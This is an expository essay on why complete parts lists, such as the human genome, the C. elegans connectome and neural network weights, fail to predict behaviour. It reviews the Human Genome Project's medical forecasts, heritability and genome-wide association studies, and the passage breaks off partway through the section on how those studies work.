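# Complete parts lists without predictive understanding: genomes, the C. elegans connectome and neural network weights

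## Parts, behaviour and what it takes to predict one from the other

A parts list is a complete inventory of a system's components, with or without the connections between them. Biologists have completed two famous ones: the full DNA sequence of the human genome and the 1986 wiring diagram of the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. In both cases, researchers then found that the full list did not let them predict what the organism would do. Writers on artificial intelligence cite the two as precedents for artificial neural networks, because engineers can look up every number in a network but still struggle to predict its behaviour.

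The phrase "parts list" owes something to Eric Lander, a geneticist who played a major role in sequencing the human genome. At a 2001 symposium, covered in Harvard Gazette's *Scientists ponder sequence of genes* (2001), he compared the new sequence to a list of 100,000 parts for a Boeing 777, which "doesn't tell you how to put it together or how it flies". He was making two complaints. An engineer with the list might be unable to build the plane, and an engineer who had built it might still be unable to explain why it stays up or predict how it would handle in a crosswind. Much of the confusion about genomes, worms and neural networks comes from treating such failures as the same.

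### Genomes

DNA is a long molecule of two strands wound round each other. Each strand carries a sequence of four kinds of chemical unit, the bases adenine (A), cytosine (C), guanine (G) and thymine (T). An A on one strand pairs with a T on the other, and a C with a G, so one string of letters records both strands. The human genome has about 3 billion pairs, which the Harvard Gazette estimated would fill 75,500 pages of The New York Times.

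A gene is a stretch of that string that holds the information for some product, usually a protein. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* (2022). Proteins are folded chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and they carry out most of the functions in cells. To make a protein, the cell copies the gene into a related molecule, RNA, and translates the copy three bases at a time. Of the 64 possible triplets, 61 each stand for one of the twenty amino acids and the other 3 mark the end of the chain, so anyone with a small table can do this translation by hand.

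Predicting how a cell will behave from its genome is harder than sequencing the genome. Only about 1.5% of the human genome codes for proteins. Some of the rest controls gene expression (which genes a cell uses, when, and how heavily), and some has no known function. A cell can also make several proteins from one gene by joining its segments in different combinations. The products of many genes regulate other genes, so the effect of a change in one part of the genome can depend on how the cell is using the rest.

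A variant is a position in the genome at which people differ, most commonly by a single base. A phenotype is a measurable trait, such as height, blood type or a disease. Some phenotypes can be predicted from a single gene. For example, a person who inherits two damaged copies of the gene CFTR has cystic fibrosis. Height, diabetes and heart disease depend on many variants and on the person's surroundings. To study traits like these, geneticists run a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which searches the genomes of many people for variants statistically associated with the trait. They can then add up the estimated effects of many variants into a polygenic score, which predicts the trait for one person. The trait's heritability, the share of its variation within a population that genetic differences account for, limits how accurate the score can be.

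NHGRI defines a genome as containing all the information an individual needs to develop and function, but it also states, in its entry on phenotype, that the environment influences an individual's traits. The two entries are compatible only if "all the information" means all the inherited instructions, not everything one would need to know to predict those traits.

### Nervous systems

Neurons are cells that pass signals to one another and to muscles, mainly through two kinds of connection. *Gap junctions* (Jin, Park and colleagues, 2020) describes both. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a substance called a neurotransmitter across a gap 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and receptors on the receiving cell respond to it. Signals cross a chemical synapse in one direction. At a gap junction, the two cells' membranes can be as little as 2 or 3 nanometres apart, and channels connect the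 insides of the cells directly, so ions and other small molecules can cross, often in both directions.

A connection between neurons has a sign, meaning that it excites or inhibits its target, and a strength. Knowing that the connection exists is not enough to determine either, and knowing which substance the sending cell releases is not always enough. Glutamate, a common neurotransmitter, usually excites, but *Neuron Names*, a paper on how to classify neurons, points out that this effect is a property of the target cell's receptors, not of the neuron that releases the glutamate. Neurons also communicate outside these contacts by releasing chemicals that diffuse through the tissue and act on cells some way off. A map of contacts does not show this extrasynaptic signalling.

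Such a map is called a connectome. It records which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. The word is newer than the worm's wiring diagram. Vogelstein (2011), in *Q&A*, reports that Patric Hagmann and Olaf Sporns coined it independently in 2005. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* traces it to "genome" and says the ending "-ome" stands for the ambition to capture all the parts of a biological system.

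*The Human Connectome* (Sporns, Tononi and Kötter, 2005) describes a connectome as a square table with a row for every element that sends signals and a column for every element that receives them. A 1 in a cell means that anatomists have confirmed a connection, whatever its strength, and a 0 means that they have confirmed there is none. For the 302 neurons of the adult worm (the hermaphrodite, its usual form), the table would have 91,204 cells. Sign, strength, signal delay and other physiological details are added as further entries wherever someone has measured them. "Connectome" can therefore mean anything from a bare grid of zeros and ones to something close to a working specification, so it helps to check which of these a given author has. The paper was about the human brain, and mostly about its regions, because Sporns and colleagues thought a map of single human neurons unrealistic.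 They expected their first draft of the human connectome to leave out changes in synapses over time, communication outside synapses, and hormones.

### Artificial networks

An artificial neural network takes its vocabulary from neurons, but its parts are numbers. Each unit in the network receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. With two inputs the rule is

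output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ the weights, b the constant, and f very often a function that turns negative totals into zero and leaves the others alone. Suppose the weights are 2 and −3 and the constant is 1. Inputs of 4 and 1 give 8 − 3 + 1 = 6. Swap the inputs, and the total is 2 − 12 + 1 = −9, so the unit's output is 0.

Training sets these numbers automatically, adjusting the weights little by little until the outputs of the whole network suit its makers. It sets the constants in the same way, and engineers usually count them among the weights. Once training stops, the weights and the architecture (the arrangement of the units) determine what the network computes. Each weight is a single number that gives both the sign and the strength of a connection, which a grid of zeros and ones does not.

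### Listing, simulating, predicting, explaining

People who say that we "have" the genome, or "understand" a circuit, may mean any of four achievements. The most modest is listing the parts. A faithful simulation goes through the same steps as the original when it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs. Predicting behaviour in new conditions means saying beforehand what the system will do in circumstances that were not used to develop the prediction method. A mechanistic explanation describes how the parts and their interactions produce the behaviour. Ordinary examples show that reaching one of these achievements does not imply having reached the earlier ones, or that the next will take only a little more effort.

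Lander's airliner example involves a parts list but no simulation. The list doesn't show how the parts fit together or how they act on each other, for instance how much lift the wing gives at a certain speed, and a simulation would need both.

An exact simulation of a system does not always let us predict its behaviour. Running the copy shows what the original will do from one starting point, provided a run of reasonable length can answer the question. But many questions are about all possible inputs, or about what happens eventually, and a perfect copy may be little help with those. Turing (1950), answering the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise, wrote that machines frequently surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps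 all its consequences.

The clearest cases of behaviour that is hard to predict from fully known parts are tiny programs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a table of instructions. With five internal states and two symbols, the table has only ten entries, but it can be very hard to tell whether the machine will ever stop if it starts on a blank tape (all zeros). In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and for the next 35 years nobody knew whether another one might run longer and then stop. One specialist, Allen Brady, predicted in 1990 that there would never be a proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) presents the proof that no such machine exists, which an online collaboration completed in 2024 after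 its software had sorted through 181,385,789 machines. The general methods failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need over 10^26 years to get that far, so nobody could have found the loop by running the program one step at a time.

For decades, people had the complete list of parts and could simulate these machines perfectly on a home computer, but they could not say whether some of them would ever stop. A theorem has now established that any five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps will run forever. For some six-state machines, the question is still open. Mathematicians single these machines out because they are hard, so they are not evidence that a worm or a language model must be hard in the same way. They do show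 that behaviour can be hard to predict even when the parts list is complete.

Another of Turing's examples supports the opposite conclusion. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. The challenger would see only the replies, but someone with the program could work out each one by routine calculation. A parts list can therefore be very useful when it is complete and a short run can settle the question.

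Tide tables show that people can predict a system's behaviour without understanding its mechanism. History Today's *Time and Tides* credits Bede, the Northumbrian monk, with noticing that high tide comes later each day in step with the rising of the moon, by 47 and a half minutes on his measurement. Hughes (2005), in *A Study in the Development of Primitive and Modern Tide Tables*, finds that people used the moon's position to gauge the tides for over a thousand years. The astronomer John Flamsteed's *A correct tide table* gave Londoners the time of high water at London Bridge for every day of 1683. Newton's *Principia*, which explained the tides by gravity, was not published until 1687.

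He would have needed something more if he had moved to a harbour where nobody had kept records, or if somebody had dredged the river. Some new conditions test a tide table more severely than others, and a new harbour is a much harder test than a new day. A mechanistic explanation is attractive partly because it may still apply in the harder cases, but it does not guarantee a prediction even in the easier ones. Anybody can explain how a lottery machine uses air jets and colliding balls to pick numbers, but nobody can predict which numbers will come up.

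### Three questions for every parts list

Since "complete" can mean so many things, it helps to put the same questions to a genome, a connectome and a set of weights:

1. What does the list contain?
2. What does it omit that bears on the behaviour in question?
3. What has anyone predicted from it, and against which baseline?

Whether an omission from a parts list matters depends on the behaviour being predicted. A wiring diagram that does not show which connections are excitatory and which are inhibitory may be enough to work out which neurons a signal could reach, but not to predict whether the worm will then turn left.

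The part people most often skip is the baseline, the score of the best simple guess that makes no use of the list. For tides, a good baseline is Bede's rule, which adds 47 and a half minutes to yesterday's time of high water. A printed table has to beat that rule to be useful. Beating a boatman who assumes that high water comes at the same hour as a week ago shows little, because he will be out by about five and a half hours and any table would do better. Similarly, a prediction of somebody's height from DNA should be compared with a guess from the parents' heights, and a prediction of what a neuron will do a second from now should be compared with the guess that it will keep doing what it is doing.

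A fair test also uses held-out data, meaning measurements that were not used to fit the model, because a flexible enough model can match almost any data it was fitted to. The test should also check whether the prediction comes from the parts list. Neuroscientists often build connectome-constrained models, in which they allow only the connections found in the connectome and either assume the other parameters or fit them to recordings. If such a model predicts well, its success may come from the wiring diagram or from the recordings. One way to find out is to scramble the wiring, refit the model and see how much worse it predicts.

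### Why the genome and the worm

The genome and the worm became the standard examples because each seemed to offer a complete parts list, so missing parts could no longer easily explain what scientists failed to understand. In a talk at Princeton, Lander compared the genome to the periodic table and said, "Very rarely do you get to see the whole" (The Daily Princetonian, 2010). The worm offered the same completeness for a nervous system, with only 302 neurons, few enough for one person to keep track of, in a transparent animal that goes through a generation in three or four days. In the proposal that helped launch the word "connectome", Sporns and colleagues warned that both genome and connectome could be fully catalogued without anyone fully understanding their functions. They added that hardly anyone had foreseen this difficulty when the genome project began.

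## The Human Genome Project: the promises and the results

The argument for sequencing the whole human genome began with cancer. In 1986, the year the worm's wiring diagram appeared, Renato Dulbecco argued in *A Turning Point in Cancer Research* that his field had to change direction. He had won a Nobel Prize for work on viruses that cause tumours, and he thought these viruses had taught biologists so much because they have so few genes. He thought the next step was to study the cell's own genes, and he preferred sequencing a whole genome to hunting for cancer genes one at a time. He later wrote in Scientific American's *From Genome to Cancer* that he had hoped the genes would lead to new research tools and, ultimately, to new therapies.

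Walter Gilbert, who had also won a Nobel Prize, for a method of sequencing DNA, went further than Dulbecco. In his 1992 essay "A Vision of the Grail", he imagined a person taking a compact disc out of a pocket and saying that it held a human being. That would be true only if the list contained nearly everything that matters about a person, while Dulbecco needed it to include only the genes that matter in cancer.

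The US government began the Human Genome Project in October 1990, planning to spend $3 billion over 15 years. On 26 June 2000, President Bill Clinton announced the first survey of the genome at the White House. Francis Collins, who led the public project, and Craig Venter, whose company Celera Genomics had competed with it, stood beside him. The White House's *Announcing the Completion of the First Survey of the Entire Human Genome* (2000) quotes Clinton as saying that humankind was about to gain "immense, new power to heal". He also said that genome science would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, diseases. Venter saw at least the potential to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes", according to WORLD's *Humbled science*.

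Clinton gave no dates, but Collins gave a timetable at a news conference. He predicted genetic diagnosis of diseases within ten years, the first treatments perhaps five years later, and a "complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in another 15 or 20 years (Wade, 2010, *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*).

### Finishing the sequence

The sequence Clinton announced was a draft that covered 90% of the genome and had more than 150,000 gaps, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Human Genome Project*. The public project and Celera published their drafts in February 2001. In April 2003 the public project declared its sequence essentially complete, at 92% and with fewer than 400 gaps. The New York Times headlined its report "Once Again, Scientists Say Human Genome Is Complete", according to Biopolitical Times' *20 Years After the Human Genome was Mapped,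 Where Are We?* (2020). A separate group, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, filled the remaining gaps in March 2022.

The last 8% of the genome took 19 years because sequencing machines read DNA in short pieces, which software joins by looking for overlaps. *The Human Genome at 10* (Calamia, 2010) gives the length of a piece as up to 900 bases on the early instruments and under 100 on most of the fast ones that followed. When a repetitive stretch is longer than a piece, the pieces from it look alike, and their overlaps don't show where each one belongs. Most of the missing sequence was of this kind, and it contained only about a hundred likely protein-coding genes. The gaps therefore do little to explain anything that went wrong with the medical forecasts.

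### The forecasts for 2010

The most detailed forecast described an imaginary patient in *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999), a lecture to the Massachusetts Medical Society. John, a 23-year-old with high cholesterol who smokes a pack of cigarettes a day, visits his doctor in 2010. His father died at 48, and heart attacks run in that side of the family. John gives a cheek swab for 15 genetic tests and gets the results a week later. Collins made up the figures and a few of the genes.

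| Condition | John's risk relative to the general population | John's lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 0.4 times | 7% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.3 times | 10% |
| Coronary artery disease | 2.5 times | 70% |
| Colon cancer | 4 times | 23% |
| Lung cancer | 6 times | 40% |

The doctor chooses drugs to suit John's DNA, and they bring his cholesterol and risk of heart disease down to normal. The doctor also plans yearly colonoscopies for him from the age of 45. The lung cancer result frightens John into giving up smoking.

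No doctor could have given a typical patient such a report in 2010. Twenty years after the lecture, Michael Joyner, a physician at the Mayo Clinic, and Nigel Paneth, an epidemiologist, reviewed it in *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*. They point out that nobody had found a gene that raises the risk of lung cancer sixfold. Smoking raises it 20- to 100-fold, so John already had a much better reason to quit. They also cite a pooled analysis of 18 studies, which found no support for the idea that people change their habits when they learn their genetic risks.

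Collins also never says how much of the benefit to John comes from the DNA test. Before the swab, John's doctor already knew about his high cholesterol, his smoking and his father's early death. Those three facts alone would have justified treating his cholesterol and urging him to quit smoking.

Collins marked his own work in *Nature* in the spring of 2010. Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, reprinted six forecasts from an old slide and judged that all of them had come true, "with some caveats". They were much tamer than the story of John:

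- **Predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions.** Companies were certainly selling them, but Duncan (2010), in *The great DNA letdown*, reported that most of the tests sold online had no scientific validation. Today, testing for rare high-risk variants, such as those in the breast cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2, is routine. Scores that combine many weak variants are another matter.
- **Ways to reduce the risk for several of those conditions.** This was true, but it was nearly true already when he forecast it. His 1999 lecture lists three inherited disorders in which treatment was preventing disease.
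- **Many primary-care doctors beginning to practise genetic medicine.** This one is doubtful. Feero (2010) wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the effect of genomics on everyday practice was probably still small in primary care. For the twentieth anniversary of the drafts, the trade magazine GEN asked Laura Hercher, who researches human genetics at Sarah Lawrence College, about the related hope that doctors would become literate in genetics. She thought that they remained well short of it. The coalition that Collins had counted on to teach them had closed in 2013 for lack of money.
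- **Genetic testing of embryos before implantation, widely available and fiercely debated.** Both parts came true, and the debate has since grown to include editing embryos.
- **A US ban on genetic discrimination.** Congress passed one in 2008. It covers health insurance and employment but not life insurance.
- **Unequal access to genetic medicine.** This was a safe bet, and it is still true.

Most of these forecasts are about what doctors, companies and legislators would do. The predicted tests only had to be on sale, even if their results were not very informative. Collins could therefore claim that all of the forecasts had come true and also admit, in the same article, that the project "has not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". A few months later he said that many early predictions had been prematurely hyped, according to Reuters' *Ten years on, genomic revolution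 only just starting* (2010).

In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* (*JAMA*, 2001), Collins and Victor McKusick, a founder of medical genetics, forecast that genetic prediction of disease risk and of drug response would reach "the medical mainstream in the next decade or so". It had not done so by 2010. A revised version of the article, *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, by Collins, McKusick and Jegalian, reported that researchers hoped to start finding genes for some of the most common illnesses within five to seven years, and this did happen roughly on schedule. By 2009, according to Wade, geneticists had completed nearly 400 genome-wide association studies and linked some 850 sites on the genome to common diseases.

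### The forecasts for 2020

For 2020, Collins and colleagues made three main predictions, all of them about treatment.

They expected doctors to routinely use genetic tests when choosing many drugs. The idea is sound, since people break down drugs at different rates, partly because of their genes. Collins reported in 2010 that doctors could accurately predict patients' responses to more than a dozen drugs. But Mary Relling of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, which tests its patients before prescribing, told GEN that such testing remained relatively rare in the United States and elsewhere. Many clinicians don't know what to do with the results, and insurers don't always pay. For some drugs, the tests have not proved worthwhile. Joyner and Paneth acknowledge that testing has prevented some rare, serious reactions, but trials that used genetic tests to set doses of warfarin, a blood thinner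 that is dangerous in the wrong amount, showed no benefit.

The prediction about new "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness was the least accurate. Companies brought out important diabetes drugs, but the most successful, semaglutide and its relatives, imitate a gut hormone that biologists had identified in the 1980s. No such drug appeared for mental illness. According to WORLD, Collins had made an even bolder version of this forecast to Congress in 2003, adding Alzheimer's disease to the list and saying that the diagnosis and treatment of mental illness would be transformed by 2020.

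Their forecast for cancer was much more accurate. They thought every tumour would probably undergo "precise molecular fingerprinting" and that patients would receive therapy to match. Jesse Salk, an oncologist who also runs a sequencing company, told GEN that the prediction was "more on the mark" than Collins probably realised. Oncologists now routinely check for changes in particular genes before they choose drugs for cancers of the lung, breast and colon. Some of these drugs also work on tumours in other organs that have the same genetic change. But not every tumour is fingerprinted, and a fingerprint often doesn't lead to a matched treatment. Joyner and Paneth report that very few patients have tumours with a clearly targetable change, and that a randomised trial of treatment chosen by tumour sequencing found no advantage over conventional treatment.

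Around the same time, Collins forecast that sequencing a person's complete genome would cost less than $1,000 by 2030. The sequencing company Illumina claimed to have reached that price in 2014. *The Human Genome Project Turns 20* (Cara, 2023) reports that the typical price had fallen to about $600 by 2023, and that Illumina was selling a machine that it said could do the job for $200. So listing the parts became easier sooner than forecast, but doctors took longer to use the list than the forecasters had expected.

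### How many genes?

The first surprise in the sequence was how few genes it contained. In his 1999 lecture, Collins put the number of human genes at about 80,000. At a meeting in 2000, geneticists ran a sweepstake on the final figure, with bets from 27,462 to 312,278, according to Biopolitical Times. Paul Dear made the lowest bet. He reasoned that people are not so different from fruit flies and doubled the fly's 13,500 genes. The 2001 drafts put the count between about 26,000 and 40,000. Dear won the sweepstake, but by 2003 even his number looked too high. The count had fallen to 21,000 by 2010 and is now about 20,000. Biologists still dispute the exact figure, partly because they disagree about what counts as a gene.

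Humans have some 20,000 protein-coding genes, about as many as *C. elegans*, a worm with about a thousand cells. This was embarrassing because many people had assumed that a more complicated animal must need more genes.

Simple arithmetic shows that the number of genes is not what limits an organism's complexity. If each of a cell's 20,000 genes could only be on or off, there would be 2^20,000 possible combinations, a number of about 6,000 digits, though real cells use very few of them. Complexity depends much more on which genes a cell uses together, and when. According to Wade, biologists were slowly coming to the explanation that humans have much the same set of protein-coding genes as other animals but regulate them in a far more elaborate way.

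### Why the letters are not enough

Nearly every cell in the body contains the same genome, but a liver cell and a neuron look and behave differently because they use different sets of genes. Proteins called transcription factors attach to short stretches of DNA, some of them far from the gene they control, and increase or decrease how often that gene is copied into RNA. The cell also winds its DNA around other proteins, leaving some stretches open and others packed away, and attaches small chemical tags that help keep genes off. This regulation depends on the type of cell, its history and the signals that reach it. A one-letter change in DNA that controls a gene may therefore have a large effect in one type of cell and none in another.

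Working out what the non-coding 98.5% of the genome does, if anything, takes experiments in many types of cell. The ENCODE project began mapping genes and the stretches of DNA that control them in 2003, the year the Human Genome Project declared the genome essentially complete. In 2010 Collins wrote that this work was continuing to define the genome's "parts list". The essentially complete sequence had been public for years by then, but biologists were still working out which stretches of it had a function.

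Biologists may know the sequence of a gene's protein without knowing what the protein does. In 2010, according to WNYC's *The Human Genome Project*, scientists knew the function of only about 6,000 of the 21,000 human genes. Current counts of genes with unknown functions depend on the standard used. One or two thousand protein-coding genes have no function recorded in a database, and the count rises to several thousand if it includes genes that biologists haven't studied in some depth. Knowing that a protein is an enzyme of a certain family, for example, helps, but it doesn't show which process in the body would fail without that protein.

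The size of the human genome is not the only problem, because much smaller genomes are also hard to understand. In 2016 Clyde Hutchison, Craig Venter and their colleagues built a bacterium with a genome of 473 genes, the smallest of any cell that can grow by itself in the laboratory. They had first designed a genome largely from existing knowledge of molecular biology, but the cells did not live. They then disrupted the genes of a larger bacterium one by one, kept those that the cell needed to survive or to grow at a reasonable speed, and built the genome from those. They still could not say what 149 of the 473 genes did. By 2019 other researchers had reduced the number of unexplained genes to about 90, in a slightly larger version of the cell.

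The researchers who had chosen every gene in this bacterium could predict that removing almost any one of them would kill or weaken it, but they could not explain why for nearly a third of the genes.

### What the genome has done for patients

The clearest successes are in single-gene diseases. Collins's laboratory was among several that found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, after years of work and at an estimated cost of $50 million. By 2010, Collins wrote, a good graduate student could do the same job in a few days. Identifying the gene can end years of tests for families with a rare disease. In Ara's *The human genome, 25 years later* (2026), Ivo Gut, who directs Spain's National Centre for Genomic Analysis, says that sequencing now identifies the responsible gene in about half of cases. His example is Imerslund-Gräsbeck syndrome, which affects about six children in a million and prevents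 them from absorbing vitamin B12 properly. Once doctors know the cause, they can give a much larger dose of the vitamin, and a child's neurological recovery can be spectacular.

A mutation in a single gene does not always predict disease. In his 1999 lecture, Collins described hereditary haemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body stores too much iron. It affects about 1 in 300 people of northern European descent, one change in one gene accounts for most cases, and doctors can prevent the damage by drawing blood. It looked ideal for mass screening, but some people with the mutation have no detectable signs and others suffer severe organ damage, so doctors could not predict from a positive test what would happen to the patient. Joyner and Paneth report that this is common, and that as laboratories test more healthy people, they keep finding carriers of supposedly harmful variants who are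 well.

It is harder to judge how much credit the project deserves for treatments. Imatinib, the best-known targeted cancer drug, blocks an abnormal protein that drives chronic myelogenous leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. It works very well, and in the main trial about 83% of the patients who started on it were alive ten years later. But biologists had identified the faulty gene in the 1980s, and Collins and colleagues were already reporting dramatic results from early trials when the genome sequence was still a draft. Imatinib's success therefore supports targeting specific genes, but it is only weak evidence for the value of sequencing the whole genome.

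Drugs that block the protein PCSK9 have a similar history. In 2003 French researchers traced very high cholesterol in certain families to mutations in the PCSK9 gene. Other researchers then found that people with broken copies of the gene had low cholesterol and few heart attacks. This suggested that blocking the protein could treat high cholesterol, and the first PCSK9 drugs, approved in 2015, lower LDL ("bad") cholesterol by about 60%. Joyner and Paneth stress that the clue came from rare families whom doctors had noticed in the clinic, not from scanning the genomes of large populations. They are right, but this counts more against the 2000s strategy of scanning populations than against the genome sequence itself.

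In January 2019 they dismissed the new cystic fibrosis drugs as having modest effects at huge cost, which was fair at the time. That October the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a three-drug combination that raised patients' lung function by about 14 percentage points compared with a placebo, a very large gain for this disease. The treatment is still very expensive. It took thirty years from the discovery of the gene to develop a drug that works well for most patients, even though researchers knew throughout which gene to target.

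Sickle-cell disease may be the best example of the human genome sequence's value. One changed letter in a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, makes red blood cells stiffen and block small vessels, which causes attacks of severe pain. Biologists have understood the fault since the 1950s, but that knowledge alone did not produce a cure. A fetus uses a different haemoglobin gene, which the mutation doesn't affect, and the body largely switches that gene off after birth. In 2007 and 2008, genome-wide association studies found that adults who keep making some fetal haemoglobin often have variants in a gene called BCL11A, whose protein was later found to switch off the fetal haemoglobin gene.

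Casgevy, which the FDA approved in December 2023, uses this. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to cut a stretch of DNA that turns on BCL11A in developing red cells, and return the cells after chemotherapy. The patient then makes fetal haemoglobin again. The cut disables BCL11A only in the red-cell line, so the gene still works in other cells that need it. In the trial behind the approval, 29 of the 31 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. Knowing the mutation had not been enough to develop this treatment, which also took a search of the whole genome and then years of work on how one type of cell uses it.

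Collins had expected gene therapy to succeed in a few conditions by 2010. According to GEN, the FDA approved two gene therapies in the project's first two decades, one for an inherited blindness in 2017 and one for spinal muscular atrophy in 2019. The 2019 treatment cost $2.125 million, and Casgevy costs $2.2 million per patient in the United States.

### Did the sequence fail, or only the forecasts?

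On the tenth anniversary, Wade concluded in The New York Times that after a decade of work, geneticists knew hardly more than before about where the causes of common diseases lay. He also wrote that genome research had transformed biology. Calamia reports that in a *Nature* survey of more than 1,000 life scientists, 90% said that the sequencing of human genomes had benefited their own research.

Other critics gave the project less credit. In *Lessons from the Human Genome Project*, Emmert-Streib, Dehmer and Yli-Harja (2017) plotted life expectancy and cancer deaths in the United States, Australia, Germany and Finland, and found that the trends of the 1980s and 1990s continued after the project ended. They concluded that it had made no noticeable difference to health. This test could miss real benefits. A cure for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 won't show up in a nation's life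 expectancy, and nobody knows how the trends would have gone without the genome. The article also compares the project to a hammer and says that people deserve the credit for whatever they make with it. That comparison weakens the criticism, because it implies that the project isn't to blame for what people have not made.

Duncan suspected that the obsession with DNA had crowded out other ways of finding drugs, and noted that the number of novel drugs approved in the United States had fallen from 53 in 1996 to 25 in 2009. But 1996 was an exceptional year, and the number reached 59 in 2018, so it seems best not to read much into either the fall or the later rise.

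The usual defence is that medicine takes time. Leon Rosenberg of Princeton and Huntington Willard of Duke replied to Wade that at least 25 years usually pass between a discovery and its use in the clinic, as they had for vaccines, antibiotics and organ transplants. Those 25 years have now passed. Collins, Doudna and colleagues (2024), in *Human Molecular Genetics and Genomics*, called the effects of mapping disease variants "profound", but two of the four authors, Collins and Eric Lander, had helped lead the project. Ara reports that Roderic Guigó, who also worked on the project, told the audience at a 25th-anniversary event that its impact had been important but not as extraordinary as promised, because "we underestimated the complexity of how these instructions are interpreted".

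Drug industry records provide a better argument in defence of the Human Genome Project. In 2024, Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drug programmes with human genetic evidence linking the target to the disease were 2.6 times as likely to get from first trials to approval as programmes without it. That is a large advantage, since most drug candidates fail, but it is a long way from curing most diseases, because nearly all the work of making a drug remains after genetics has suggested a target.

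On this evidence, the sequence gave biologists what Dulbecco wanted, a complete set of genes to investigate for cancer and much else. Gilbert's compact disc idea failed, and better sequencing would not have saved it, because the disc doesn't record which genes a cell is using, what its owner eats or whether he smokes. The forecasters knew this. Collins and colleagues wrote that common diseases arise from a complex interplay of heredity, diet, lifestyle and environment, but they still attached dates to their predictions. *Precision Medicine in 2030* (Denny and Collins, 2021) describes a medicine that takes account of genes, environment and lifestyle together, and sets out new hopes for 2030.

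Their worst mistake was to underestimate how many genes contribute to common diseases. Collins and colleagues reported that researchers expected five to ten genes, "and perhaps more", to be involved in diabetes. With so few, each gene might matter enough to test for, explain to a patient like John and target with a drug. Joyner and Paneth wrote that many hundreds of variants had been linked to diabetes, and to each of several other common conditions. Even together, the variants linked to a condition explained only a small part of who develops it.

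## Height and the missing heritability

Height is the clearest example of how wrong the early guesses about gene numbers were. It is easy to measure, runs strongly in families, and has been studied by geneticists for well over a century. By 2008, geneticists had a finished genome sequence and good evidence that genes accounted for most of the differences in height between people, but the variants they had found accounted for only about 5% of those differences.

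### A ratio of variances

"Differences between people" here means variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Geneticists split the variance of a trait, V_P, into three parts:

V_P = V_A + V_N + V_E

V_A comes from additive genetic effects, where each copy of a variant adds or subtracts the same amount whatever else is in the genome. V_N comes from genetic effects that don't add up so neatly, such as a variant that matters only in people who also carry a certain other one. V_E covers everything else, including diet, illness, luck and slips with the tape measure. Narrow-sense heritability is

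h² = V_A / V_P

and broad-sense heritability adds V_N to the top of the fraction.

According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, height has a standard deviation of about 7 cm, and studies of relatives put its heritability at about 80%. The total variance, V_P, is then 49 square centimetres. Additive genetic variance, V_A, makes up about 39 of that, and everything else makes up about 10. If everyone had the same additive genetic score, heights would still have a standard deviation of about 3 cm.

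Heritability describes variation across a population, so a figure of 80% doesn't mean that a man of 180 cm owes 144 cm to his genes and 36 cm to his environment. It also depends on people's surroundings. If a famine hit half the country and raised V_E from 10 to 39, heritability would fall to 50% without any change in anyone's DNA. A highly heritable trait can still be easy to change. South Korean women born in 1996 grew about 20 cm taller than those born a century earlier, a change much too fast for evolution to explain.

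### What twins can show

Much of the evidence for the 80% came from twins. Identical twins have the same genome. Fraternal twins are genetically like any other siblings and share half of the additive variance on average. If c² is the share of variance due to the surroundings that twins have in common, the expected correlations are

identical twins: r_I = h² + c²
fraternal twins: r_F = ½h² + c²

Subtracting one from the other removes c² and leaves half of h², so

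h² = 2 × (r_I − r_F)

For height, typical correlations are about 0.90 for identical twins and 0.50 for fraternal twins, which gives 2 × 0.40 = 0.80.

Doubling the difference between identical and fraternal twins' correlations gives the heritability only if identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' in any way that affects the trait. Doubling the difference also doubles any error in it. If more similar environments added 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation, an estimate of 80% should have been 70%.

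The formula also assumes that genetic effects add up. Identical twins share every combination of genes, while fraternal twins share few of them, so interactions between genes widen the gap between the two correlations. The formula counts the variance from an interaction between two genes one and a half times, and treats all of it as additive.

Finally, the formula assumes that people choose partners without regard to the trait. But tall people tend to pair up with other tall people, a pattern geneticists call assortative mating. This makes fraternal twins more genetically alike than the formula assumes, which lowers the estimate.

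### How a genome-wide association study works

Researchers can't identify specific variants from a twin study, so they use a genome-wide association study (GWAS). They take DNA from many people and run it on a chip that reads several hundred thousand single-letter variants, or SNPs. Everyone has two copies of each chromosome (apart from the sex chromosomes), so at each SNP a person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given letter. For each SNP, the researchers fit a line relating height to that number, adjusting for sex, age and ancestry, and check whether its slope differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

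The chip leaves out most variants, but it doesn't need to measure them all. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, a correlation known as linkage disequilibrium. A SNP on the chip can therefore serve as a proxy for a neighbour that actually affects height. For the same reason, a GWAS is better at locating regions associated with height than at identifying the causal variants within them. *Towards identification of molecular mechanisms of short stature* describes it as a rare exception for researchers to have shown that the associated SNP is itself causal.

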